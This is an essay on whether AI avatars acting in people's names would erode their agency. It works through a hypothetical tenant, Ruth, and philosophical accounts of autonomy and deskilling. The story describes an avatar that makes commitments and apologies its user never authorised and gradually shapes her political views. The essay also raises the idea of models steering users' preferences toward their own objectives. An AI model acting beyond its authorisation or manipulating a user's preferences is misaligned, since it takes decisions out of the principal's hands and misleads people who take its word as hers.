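# Whether Delegating Life to AI Avatars Would Erode Human Agency

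## What living through an AI avatar would involve

An AI avatar is an artificial intelligence system that acts in a particular person's name towards other people or their systems. It may have the person's face and voice, or only an email account and permission to use it. The person it acts for is its principal, a term from the law of agency for anyone who appoints a broker or a solicitor. People have long acted through others in this way, but avatars are cheaper than brokers and available at all hours, and some of their makers offer them for nearly every part of life. That raises the question of whether people who lived largely through avatars would keep their agency, meaning their capacity to form aims and act on them.

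An AI avatar's words and choices count as those of the person it represents. If a tenant's avatar accepts her landlord's offer, the landlord will expect her to pay. A chatbot that advises her on how to answer is different because the landlord hears only from her. An agent might run errands for her, such as comparing train fares or clearing out a photo library, but nobody else takes what it does as her word. A digital twin, in the strict sense, is a model that predicts a person. A researcher might use one to estimate how she would answer a survey question, but the estimate doesn't commit her to anything.

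These distinctions apply to acts more than to products, and one product can perform every kind of act in a single afternoon. Companies also use the words loosely. Some use "twin" to sell systems that speak for people, and some use "avatar" for the animated face that an assistant shows to its own user.

### Systems in use in late 2026

Some executives already have avatars that talk to their staff. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, at first to help him draft. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can try out ideas on it before bringing them to him. At the cloud storage company Wasabi, a marketing executive used an avatar to address the Tokyo sales team in Japanese. Reception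 varies, however. When Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his double for student meetings, he found that the students wanted to meet him instead.

Job candidates' avatars are at an earlier stage. Ashutosh Garg, who runs the recruitment software company Eightfold AI, has launched TwinCafe, where job seekers upload a résumé and work samples and receive a link to a "twin" that a recruiter can question about, say, a career break. According to *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026), Garg expects such twins to take the first interview soon, perhaps with the recruiter's own agent asking the questions, though so far this is only his prediction about his own product.

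The nearest thing to a general-purpose avatar is Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it can fill in forms, send email and negotiate on a person's behalf, with results such as selling a car for more or lowering a bill. Muse can also phone customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Gen-ai.news' *Meta gives its Muse AI agent video avatars* (2026) reports that Muse can have its own email address, which it uses to send and receive messages for its user. Bell's *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (2026) notes that this lets the user forward it particular messages without handing over a whole inbox.

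Muse also has a video face. tbreak describes a model for live video conversation, and Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced voice and "expressive avatars" for the app in November. The face represents the agent, and the user is the one who sees it. Lance Ulanoff, who wrote TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, has a Muse that appears as a fat, furry cartoon called Charlie. The executives' doubles mostly talk, using a person's manner or likeness, whereas Muse mostly acts and doesn't take on anyone's likeness. There is no obvious obstacle to a company giving an agent like Muse a person's likeness and manner.

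Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" in every part of life. Other businesses may not want to deal with such an agent. The restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task such agents can complete. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,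 Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. On METR's original chart, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months.

METR's tasks are largely software tasks, though, and a 50% success rate would be poor for signing leases. Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Writing a good apology is probably more like those tasks than like solving a programming problem.

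### One woman's avatar

Suppose a woman called Ruth, who plans staff rotas for a hospital and rents a flat, gets an avatar. At first it handles her mail, setting aside newsletters, flagging a letter from the letting agency and drafting replies, which she corrects and sends. Ulanoff used Muse in much the same way. It found an important message he had missed and drafted a reply, which he helped edit before it went out.

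In the letter, the landlord asks to raise the rent from £1,400 a month to £1,600. Ruth tells the avatar that she will pay up to £1,500, that she would like a two-year lease, and that she would give up her parking space to get one. The avatar exchanges eleven messages with the agency and gets an offer of £1,470 for two years, without the parking space. She reads the terms and accepts. Ruth wrote none of the messages, but she set the aims and limits of the negotiation and made the final decision.

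Next the avatar attends Ruth's meetings, with her face and voice. For some weeks it reports figures she has approved. Then a ward manager asks whether Ruth's team could cover Sunday nights from January. Ruth has left no instruction about Sundays, but the avatar infers from her old messages that she would agree, so it agrees. She receives nine summaries that day and does not open the one for this meeting.

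At this third step, delegation becomes substitution. Delegation is giving another person or system authority to act for you while you keep the right to instruct and recall it. Substitution is an avatar doing something in a person's place without that person's attention or decision. The two can overlap, as they do here, because Ruth could still recall her avatar the next day but had no part in the promise about Sundays. If the avatar had said it would check with her and then waited for her answer, she would have delegated only the talking, even with her likeness on the screen.

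Something similar already happens with the AI doubles on sale. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management, has one that holds about 100 conversations a day. When the reporter for The Straits Times asked it about a hypothetical company selling peanut brittle to children, it told her, in a voice much like Rachitsky's, that her real customers were the parents. Rachitsky may well agree, but he had probably never considered the question.

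Meta promises that Muse will check with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. According to SiliconANGLE, it compares each action with policies the user has already authorised and asks for approval only if none of them fits. A policy is a decision made in advance, and how much it settles depends on how narrow it is. An instruction to confirm dental appointments settles nearly everything in the resulting message, while an instruction to keep up with the family leaves almost all of it to the agent. A busy user can also approve a request without reading it, so asking for approval does not guarantee that the user makes a decision.

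The later steps of Ruth's story are all past that line. Her avatar looks for a partner for her. It chats with strangers for weeks in her style, drops the ones it predicts will bore her, and puts a dinner in her calendar. It also apologises in her name to her brother, whom she has not spoken to since they quarrelled over the sale of their mother's house. She had told it to keep up with the family, and she learns about the apology from his reply.

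Finally, the avatar forms Ruth's political opinions. It reads the news for her, tells her where she stands on the council's plan to build housing on a car park, and sends comments to the council in her name. Ruth set the avatar's aims when it negotiated her rent, but now the avatar gives her the aims it then acts on, so she would no longer be in charge even if it did exactly what she wanted.

A high-fidelity avatar, one whose choices closely match those its principal would have made, might get every one of these steps right. Researchers have begun to test how close the match is. Even if it were perfect, and Ruth would have offered the Sundays and written the same apology herself, people would still disagree about whether she had lost anything.

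### Three accounts of autonomy

Part of that disagreement concerns autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value or reason one's own.

On one view, an action is a person's own if, on reflection, they endorse the desire behind it. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), observed that people have desires about their desires. An addict who craves a drug may also want not to act on the craving, and if he takes the drug, he acts against that second desire. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order values. Dworkin allowed that someone who chooses to do whatever a priest or a leader tells him can be autonomous, and the same reasoning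 seems to apply to someone who chooses to delegate to an avatar.

On this account, it hardly matters who typed the message. The lease easily meets the standard. The apology could too, if Ruth later reads it and finds that it says what she had wanted to say for years, even though she had not endorsed it when her brother read it.

Ruth's politics are a harder case, because she may wholeheartedly endorse her view of the car park, but by standards that a year of the avatar's briefings helped to form. Because of this kind of problem, John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) looked at how a person came to have a desire. Roughly, the desire is their own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it, provided that they were able to reflect and were not deceiving themselves.

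The test for Ruth is to show her what the avatar chose for her to read and what it left out. If she doesn't mind, the opinion is hers, but if she is appalled, it wasn't hers even before she saw this, however firmly she held it. The test needs a record, and Meta promises Muse's users a complete audit trail of what the agent has done, but a list of actions may not show how a year of suggestions changed the user.

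In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as their mind. It requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and will stay there for life with enough food. The man can choose when to eat and sleep, and might even come to endorse his routine, but he has too little to choose from to be autonomous.

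An avatar can widen a person's options, as it did for the executive who addressed an audience in Tokyo in Japanese, but it can also help to narrow them. If every letting agency dealt only with avatars, Ruth could no longer choose to bargain for herself, and whoever controlled her avatar would be well placed to steer her. Heavy delegation passes the endorsement test more easily than the others, but Ruth is least able to secure Raz's conditions alone, because they depend on what landlords, employers and software companies do.

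### Four senses of agency

Ruth could lose some things without losing her autonomy. She might forget how to bargain, or regret not having spoken to her brother herself, while still governing her life by her own values. Agency therefore needs to be divided into four parts. A person has authorship when what others do in her name expresses aims and values that she holds and would endorse on reflection. She has competence when she has the skill and judgment to do a thing, or to tell whether someone else did it well. She participates when she does the thing herself. She has influence when her choices affect what happens, including in markets and politics.

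In the rent negotiation, Ruth gave up only participation. The aims were hers, she could have bargained herself, she was able to judge the terms, and her instructions changed what she pays. Few people would consider this much of a loss, but many would see the apology differently. The view that some things must be done in person to have their value is about participation in cases like the apology. Zuckerberg's own example leaves room for this view, since his agent plans the recipes and orders the ingredients while he and his daughter do the baking. Ruth's brother also has a stake in the apology because he believes he has heard from his sister, so the question of how avatars affect relationships concerns other people as well as the avatars' principals.

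People can lose competence without anyone noticing. Suppose an avatar negotiates Ruth's rent for ten years, and then she decides to do it herself. She knows what she wants, she makes the call, and the agency takes £20 off because she asked. She has authorship, participation and some influence. But she no longer knows what flats like hers cost or when an agency is bluffing, and she cannot tell that she could have had the £90 reduction her neighbour got. Deskilling means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine exercises it instead. People who expect abilities to decline are making a claim about competence, and a low rent obtained by the avatar is not evidence against that claim.

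Ruth loses authorship of her opinion about the car park if she would reject it on learning how she came by it. She may still keep the other parts of her agency, since she goes to the council meeting in person, understands the plan, speaks well and changes two councillors' votes, though for an aim that is not her own. Whether an avatar's acts remain the person's own is mainly a question of authorship. People who think delegation extends a person's agency also rely on authorship, because they think Ruth gains when more of what she wants happens in more places than she could reach alone. They are concerned with authorship and influence together, and give little weight to participation.

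As an example of lost influence, suppose Ruth goes back to her rota meetings. She comes prepared, says what she thinks and judges the proposals well, but the other eight participants are avatars that settled the rota among themselves the night before. Dismissing her own avatar would not give Ruth her influence back, because the other eight would still be in the meeting. The position that sensible individual choices weaken people collectively concerns cases like this. Its most general form is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

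## The case that delegation extends a person's agency

On the most hopeful view, Ruth's avatar adds to her agency by getting more of what she wants done. People have long acted through lawyers, brokers and secretaries. A woman who buys a house through a solicitor has still bought a house, because she authorised the purchase and could have called it off. An avatar acts for Ruth on the same terms. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) points out that help of this kind now goes mainly to the wealthy. AI agents could bring it to everyone else, and if it adds to the agency of the wealthy, it should add to theirs too.

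### Acting through other people

The idea that authorising an act makes it one's own is old. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes called a representative the "actor" and the person who authorised his actions their "author". Pattison and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI agents. They hold that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own, because it is only the principal's means of using hers. In medicine, a relative may speak for a patient who can't speak for herself, and a doctor who refused to listen to the relative would be overriding the patient. The law of agency also limits delegates, who owe the principal loyalty, care and obedience, and do wrong if they go beyond what she authorised.

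The analogy fits Ruth's rent negotiation well, since she set the limits and accepted the terms. It fits the promise about Sundays less well. The law often holds a principal to a promise she never authorised if she let the other side believe her agent could make it. That rule protects the ward manager, but it doesn't show that Ruth decided anything. Her right to revoke is also limited, because dismissing the avatar wouldn't take back an apology her brother has already read.

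Cost is another difference. Most people hire a solicitor a few times in their lives and handle nearly everything else themselves, because solicitors are expensive. The long history of human delegation is therefore mostly about people who delegated a small part of their affairs, and is weak evidence about people who might delegate most of them.

Accounts of autonomy based on endorsement support the argument more strongly. Dworkin's account allows delegation as long as the person endorses it, and on Frankfurt's, delegation could even bring a person's conduct closer to her own will. Suppose Ruth gives in whenever the letting agent raises his voice, and hates doing so. An avatar that holds out for £1,500 acts on the desire she endorses, which she would have acted against on the phone.

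### Notebooks, secretaries and the mind

Some philosophers go further and think that a tool can be part of its user's mind. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should also count when it happens outside. They discussed the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Players often press the button that rotates a shape just to find out whether it will fit. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, compared with about 1,000 in the imagination.

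Their better-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, remembers the address. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They count the information in the notebook as Otto's belief because he rarely acts without the notebook, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what he reads there. He also consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last condition was necessary. They thought that a secretary or an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs in the same way.

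Brie Gertler considers the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim about processes. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that critics have also disputed from the start what separates helping a mind from being part of it.

Ruth's avatar stores her rent limit much as Otto's notebook stores an address. But the notebook affects the world only when Otto reads it and acts, while the avatar promised the Sundays without Ruth reading anything. Language models also don't easily meet the condition of automatic trust. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that these models are systematically overconfident, so a sensible user checks them, and a model used that way is "consulted, not extended". They prefer the looser idea of an "AI extender", which doesn't require automatic trust but carries risks of dependency and manipulation.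 Andy Clark returned to the question in 2025. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that generative AI can in principle be part of an extended mind, and called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep outsourced thinking from degrading a person's own.

Whether Ruth checks what the avatar does probably matters more to her agency than whether it is part of her mind. Frankfurt's addict acts against his own will when he gives in to his craving, even though the craving is in his own mind. A solicitor can carry out her client's wishes without being part of the client's mind. The case for delegation therefore doesn't depend on the extended mind thesis.

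The thesis has more bearing on how other people may treat an avatar. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. It argues that even if an AI system only supports someone's reasoning, anyone who disrupts it owes a justification in proportion to the damage. That requirement would protect Ruth from a company that altered her avatar on a whim. But the same company may have made the avatar. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* observes that when people extend their minds into their phones, they rely on things that firms own, monitor and manipulate.

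### Saving effort for what matters

John Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018) offers a framework for deciding when to hand a task to software. It discusses the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's 1911 remark that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. Whitehead compared thoughts to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times in a battle. If an assistant deals with trivial matters, its user can save her thought for important ones. The writer Nicholas Carr objected that people who stop exercising their minds will also become less able to think about important matters.

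Danaher replied that losing one skill is different from losing the ability to think, and that some skills are no great loss. After his bank began sorting his spending automatically and suggesting budgets, he stopped keeping track in his head. He assumed he was getting worse at it, but he saved more money each month. He had never enjoyed budgeting, so he had nothing to regret unless the software failed.

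He added that people short of money or time often have little attention left for anything else. He cited research in which people short of money scored up to 15 IQ points lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. An assistant that took over some of their paperwork might free the attention they need to deal with the shortage.

Danaher's framework applies this reasoning task by task. A user may be able to let a skill go if the task matters mainly for its result and she is unlikely to lose access to the assistant. If she values doing the task, or might have to manage alone, she should keep practising. She should also consider who built the assistant and why. Having it filter her options can help when there are far too many, but when there are only a few, she has little reason to accept filtering from a company whose motives she strongly objects to. She can automate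 a text saying that she has arrived safely, but some messages to friends and partners have value because she is paying attention at that moment, and she should write those herself.

By these standards Ruth should delegate her rent negotiation and probably write to her brother herself. The promise about Sundays is harder to judge. Danaher was writing about assistants that mostly made suggestions, and he answered worries about autonomy partly by noting that users still chose whether to follow them. An avatar can remove that choice. He saw this difficulty with a robot vacuum cleaner, whose owner can take credit for buying it but not for the vacuuming.

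Saved effort also adds to a person's agency only if she uses it for something she wants to do. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, describes users as trading the quality of decisions against the effort of making them. Ruth might sensibly accept a slightly worse lease to save two evenings. The trade extends her agency if she spends those evenings learning Italian, as she has meant to for years, but she gains very little if she spends them approving the avatar's other requests.

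### People who find it hard to act unaided

Without an avatar, some people would not act at all. A man whose speech strangers find hard to follow could have an avatar ring the council about a broken lift. A tenant who speaks little English could use one to dispute a deduction from her deposit. Someone with two jobs and a sick parent could use one to apply for a benefit whose forms take six hours to complete. They give up little participation by delegating, because they wouldn't have done these things alone. Some may also gain privacy, such as a mother who no longer needs her daughter to interpret for her at the doctor's.

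Disability activists made a similar point long before AI. The independent living movement holds that people are independent when they control the help they get, whether or not they could manage without it. But much depends on the helper. In *Ethics of Possibility*, O'Brien (2006) contrasted personal assistants who act as "guards or keepers" of the people who rely on them with those who act as allies. An avatar could become a keeper if it answered before a slow speaker had finished, or if officials got used to dealing with it instead of with her.

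### A right to send an avatar

An avatar is little use to these people if websites block it, as Resy has said it will. Pattison and colleagues therefore propose a delegation principle: anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent they have authorised. They compare the agent to a web browser, which the user chooses, and to a screen reader, the software that reads pages aloud to blind people. A platform might object that it can already stop customers from lending their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for the service, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer.

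The right would come with conditions. Agents would have to identify themselves and stay within what their users authorised, and platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents. Platforms could still restrict agents to prevent specific harms, such as fraud or overloaded servers, if no milder measure would work. A support group could keep agents out if it had a good reason. As of July 2026, American law seemed to be moving away from such a right. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, Pattison and colleagues saw a standard forming that requires an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform.

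They expect that a right to delegate would shift power from platforms to users. An agent could do things its user would never have got round to, such as comparing prices across shops, challenging an unfair charge, or moving her to another service. It could choose what she reads according to goals she endorses on reflection, whereas a social media feed is built to hold her attention. Agents could also find that thousands of their users share a complaint and organise a joint response.

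Pattison and colleagues are right to compare agents with the present internet, where platforms already steer what people see and buy, rather than with a neutral alternative. But the gains depend on the agent acting in its user's interest, and Meta, which makes Muse, also runs some of the largest platforms. Moreover, the principle is about what others may prevent Ruth from doing, so she could have every right to send an avatar to her meetings and still be worse off for sending it.

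### A bargain over noise

Economists have another reason to expect gains from delegation. Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many of their conflicts privately if bargaining were easy. Usually it isn't, because people have to find each other, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them, burdens that economists call transaction costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier argued that AI agents could massively reduce these costs. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, imagines each person's agent as a "fiduciary extension of yourself", meaning a representative with a duty to act in that person's interest. Such an agent might take into account that the person will tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday.

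Suppose the man in the flat above Ruth's practises the trumpet on Sunday mornings, and the building's rules allow it. A year of quiet Sundays would be worth £120 to Ruth, and the man would move his practice to another day for anything over £50. If she paid him £80, she would be £40 better off and he would be £30 better off. But Ruth doesn't know his price, dreads knocking on his door, and would have to check that he kept his word. He would find bargaining just as unpleasant. If each would pay £40 to avoid the trouble, bargaining would cost them £80 in total for a gain of £70, so he keeps playing on Sundays. If avatars do the bargaining for £1 each, the deal goes through, leaving Ruth £39 better off and the trumpeter £29.

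Ruth has gained influence because her wish for quiet now affects what happens on Sundays. The trumpeter has agreed to a change that a ban would have forced on him. Krier thinks agents could do the same for large groups. If a factory's owners wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price, though no resident could have bargained with the owners alone. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, envisages agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate cheaply for people. These are mostly proposals so far, but Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment in which personal agents help people at an event to meet and to negotiate community decisions.

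The outcome of a bargain also depends on who starts with which rights. If the building's rules had given Ruth a right to quiet, the trumpeter would have had to offer her at least £120 for something worth £50 to him. He would have moved his practice without being paid, and Ruth would have kept her £80. Starting rights can also change whether there is any noise. If Ruth had only £30 to spare, she couldn't buy quiet, but if she had started with the right to it, she might well have refused £50 to give it up. Krier accepts this and leaves the starting rights to the law and democratic politics. He also suggests public vouchers so that poorer people can have agents, although people with weaker agents may still get worse deals.

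### Choosing means and choosing ends

Ruth never told her avatar how much a quiet Sunday was worth to her, and she has probably never put a price on one. To strike the trumpet bargain, the avatar would have to estimate that price from her past behaviour, and its estimate would settle how much money she gives up for sleep. Choosing a means often involves choosing between ends in this way. When the avatar negotiated her rent, Ruth had already told it that she would give up her parking space for a longer lease. Otherwise it would have had to decide which mattered more to her. A good solicitor would ring and ask, and so could an avatar, but answering each question would take some of the effort that the avatar was supposed to save Ruth.

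The analogy with human delegates works best when people delegate means rather than ends. A client tells her broker that she wants to retire at 60, and the broker finds the investments. Few people ask a broker whether they should want to retire. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coined "midtended" for thinking with generative AI, which it places between creation directed from within and thinking that extends into outside tools. *Doom Researching* distinguishes using AI to find a reference from using it to determine which questions matter, and calls the latter "disruptive offloading". According to *Is it Me?* (2026), avatars that speak for people in virtual reality displace their users' authorship and decision-making instead of transparently extending their agency.

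Defenders of delegation can answer that people sometimes choose to let others set their aims, as novices do when they enter a monastery. If Ruth believes her avatar reads council papers more carefully than she does, and decides to follow its advice on planning, it is hard to deny that the decision is hers. But this answer works only if she judged the avatar by her own standards, and its briefings may have changed those standards.

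This can happen without the avatar deceiving her. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) discusses assistants that help form a user's habits by asking permission to try new ways of acting for her. It also raises the possibility that the underlying models could tinker with users' preferences to reach the models' own objectives. Krier wants an agent to keep up with its principal as she changes. But if the agent is causing the changes, a close match between them is poor evidence that it serves her well.

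Danaher replies that nobody's preferences are entirely of their own making. For centuries, the Church shaped what Europeans wanted, and he doubts that technology companies have more power over people's choices than it had. He grants that assistants can continuously adjust their influence to each user, and that a few profit-seeking companies control most assistants. But he thinks users can still judge whether a choice has made them happy, and stop using an assistant if it hasn't.

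The comparison with the Church shows that outside influence needn't destroy autonomy. But happiness is a poor test of Ruth's opinion about the car park, because she could be content with it and still be mistaken about how she came to hold it. To find out, she would need information that the avatar had not selected, perhaps from a neighbour who has read the plans and disagrees with her. Her wish for a lower rent doesn't raise this doubt, because she had it before she had an avatar.

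## The case that abilities decline when an avatar exercises them

If Ruth's neighbour gives her reasons to oppose the housing on the car park, she still has to weigh them against what her avatar has told her. Some philosophers and engineers would doubt that she could do this well after leaving such questions to the avatar for years. Their argument has four steps:

1. People keep the abilities to choose, to judge and to persist with a decision only by using them.
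2. An avatar removes occasions for using them.
3. Supervising an avatar takes the same abilities.
4. So a person who delegates enough becomes unable to direct her avatar.

If the first two steps are right, a principal will lose competence. If the claim about supervision is also right, that loss threatens her authorship and influence too, because she can't correct her avatar if she can't tell whether it is acting well. This can happen even when the avatar is competent and loyal. A better avatar may even speed up the decline, since Ruth will have fewer reasons to step in.

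### Choosing as exercise

The claim that choosing takes practice is much older than AI. John Stuart Mill made it in *On Liberty* (1859), in a discussion of custom. He argued that someone who does a thing because everyone does it makes no choice, and that mental and moral powers, like muscles, are "improved only by being used". A person who chooses his own plan of life has to observe his situation, foresee what will follow, decide, and then hold to the decision. The more of his conduct he decides for himself, the more he exercises these abilities.

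Mill had three objections to following custom. The custom may rest on narrow or misread experience, and it may not suit the person. Even when it is good and suits him, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of his powers. A good avatar could avoid the first two by drawing on wide experience and fitting its choices to Ruth, but it could not avoid the third. When it stands up to the letting agent for her, she gets the result she wants but is no firmer the next time a ward manager shouts at her.

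Mill also imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thought that replacing even the stunted people of his own day with them would be a considerable loss. He granted that someone who let others choose for him might be guided along a good path and kept from harm, but he asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. A critic could accept that unused judgment weakens but reject Mill's claim about its value, arguing that if Ruth's life goes well, it doesn't matter how good her judgment is. But Ruth would still need some judgment to notice if her life stopped going well.

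The ethicist Muriel Leuenberger, in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'* (2024), applies a similar argument to personal identity. Following existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre, she holds that people create themselves by choosing. Someone who always uses AI to find music, a career or a political candidate might forget how to find them herself. Leuenberger thinks even bad choices can help people develop. For example, someone who is unhappy after moving to a new city may take up a hobby because of it. Ruth's avatar drops the strangers it predicts will bore her, so she may never find out that she could have liked one of them. Leuenberger accepts that designers could build systems that broaden users' tastes, and she worries most about people leaving their largest decisions to AI.

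It isn't clear how much practice Ruth would lose by delegating only some of her choices. Mill wrote as if nearly every choice exercised the same powers. If he was right, Ruth could leave decisions about her rent to the avatar and still exercise her judgment by planning rotas. If judgment about rents is a separate skill, she would lose only that skill. Either way, delegating a few tasks does limited harm, and the argument applies mainly to people who delegate most of their choices.

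People can reach that point without making an unreasonable decision. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. It describes this kind of loss as the easiest to detect, because trainees who once did well in assessments start to do badly. Nobody assesses Ruth's bargaining, so a decline in it could go unnoticed.

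### Writing and calculators

An obvious reply is that people have lost skills to tools before and been better off. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. Few people today can recite long poems or do long division quickly, and hardly anyone minds. In *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, Boyd notes that people have offloaded thinking onto objects since the stylus and tablet. He considers the comparison of AI to an e-bike, which can take riders farther or let them coast.

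This reply, like Danaher's, is that unused skills do fade but the loss doesn't always matter. It works well for arithmetic. A shopkeeper who can't divide 4,368 by 56 can still decide what to charge, and she hardly needs to supervise her calculator, because the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

Whether to apologise to a brother depends on who is asking. If Ruth's avatar gets it wrong, she can check its answer only against her own view of the quarrel. Boyd similarly distinguishes offloading from "cognitive outsourcing", which used to mean trusting other people's judgment about the news or about what one should do. He suggests that AI may turn offloading into outsourcing. Writing and calculators mostly left such judgments to their users. Their history shows that people can lose skills and still direct their lives, but not that they can supervise a system that makes the judgments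 for them.

### Supervising without practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the supervision problem for industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automated a process because they considered the human operator unreliable, then left the operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed. Bainbridge pointed out that automation had left the operator least prepared for this work.

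An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched the process for years may be a novice again, yet he takes over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. His knowledge fades as well, since people recall best what they use often. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

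Even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so when the two disagree, it is unclear which to believe. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor had "an impossible task".

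Ruth is in a similar position with her nine daily summaries. To see that her avatar shouldn't have promised the Sunday nights, she would need to know who is on leave in January and how tired her team is. She used to learn this at the meetings the avatar now attends.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that, because developers commonly train models on people's responses, careless approvals could reinforce the kind of work that a careful supervisor would have rejected.

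The problem may be worse for people who grow up with avatars. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which later supervisors wouldn't have. Ruth bargained with landlords before she had an avatar, but a niece of hers might never do so. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) predicts a similar gap at work, because the tasks companies are likely to automate first are the ones that teach junior staff. Charles Ess, who writes on digital ethics, fears that such systems will undermine people's opportunities to acquire virtues as well as practise them.

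Critics' most direct reply to the claim about supervision is that supervising doesn't take the same abilities as doing. A diner can tell that the soup is too salty without being able to cook, and a patient can tell whether her new knee works. This reply succeeds for many errands. Ruth doesn't need to be a good negotiator to compare her rent with her neighbour's. But some results are hard to judge for someone who didn't do the task. Ruth couldn't tell from her brother's warm reply whether the avatar had apologised for the right things, or whether she had owed him an apology at all.

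A second AI system, perhaps from another company, could check the first and might catch many errors, particularly factual ones. But Bainbridge, considering automatic alarms for plant operators, asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working. Ruth would face a similar problem if one system advised her to apologise and the other advised her to wait, because she would have to judge between them.

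### Moral skills and new skills

Shannon Vallor extended the argument to ethics in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), starting from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by habit. An honest person has learned whom to tell the truth, when, how, and how much of it to tell, and nobody learns this from a textbook. Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Before writing to her brother, Ruth would have had to work out what she had done wrong, how much to concede and whether he was ready to hear from her, but the avatar did this for her.

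Vallor's own example was automated weapons. Armies often promise to keep a human supervisor who can veto an attack, but with some systems the supervisor has only a fraction of a second to decide. She argued that even supervisors with more time would need expertise that comes from making such decisions themselves, and nobody would be making them any more. She also thought the loss of moral skill would matter even if machines made better decisions, much as it would be sad if nobody could make beautiful things by hand.

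She conceded, however, that computers had given many workers harder and more interesting jobs in place of filing and copying. She also accepted that whether a technology deskills its users is an empirical question. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) builds on her work and suggests that people who lose technical skills might gain in judgment and virtue instead, if they pay attention to how their capacities are changing.

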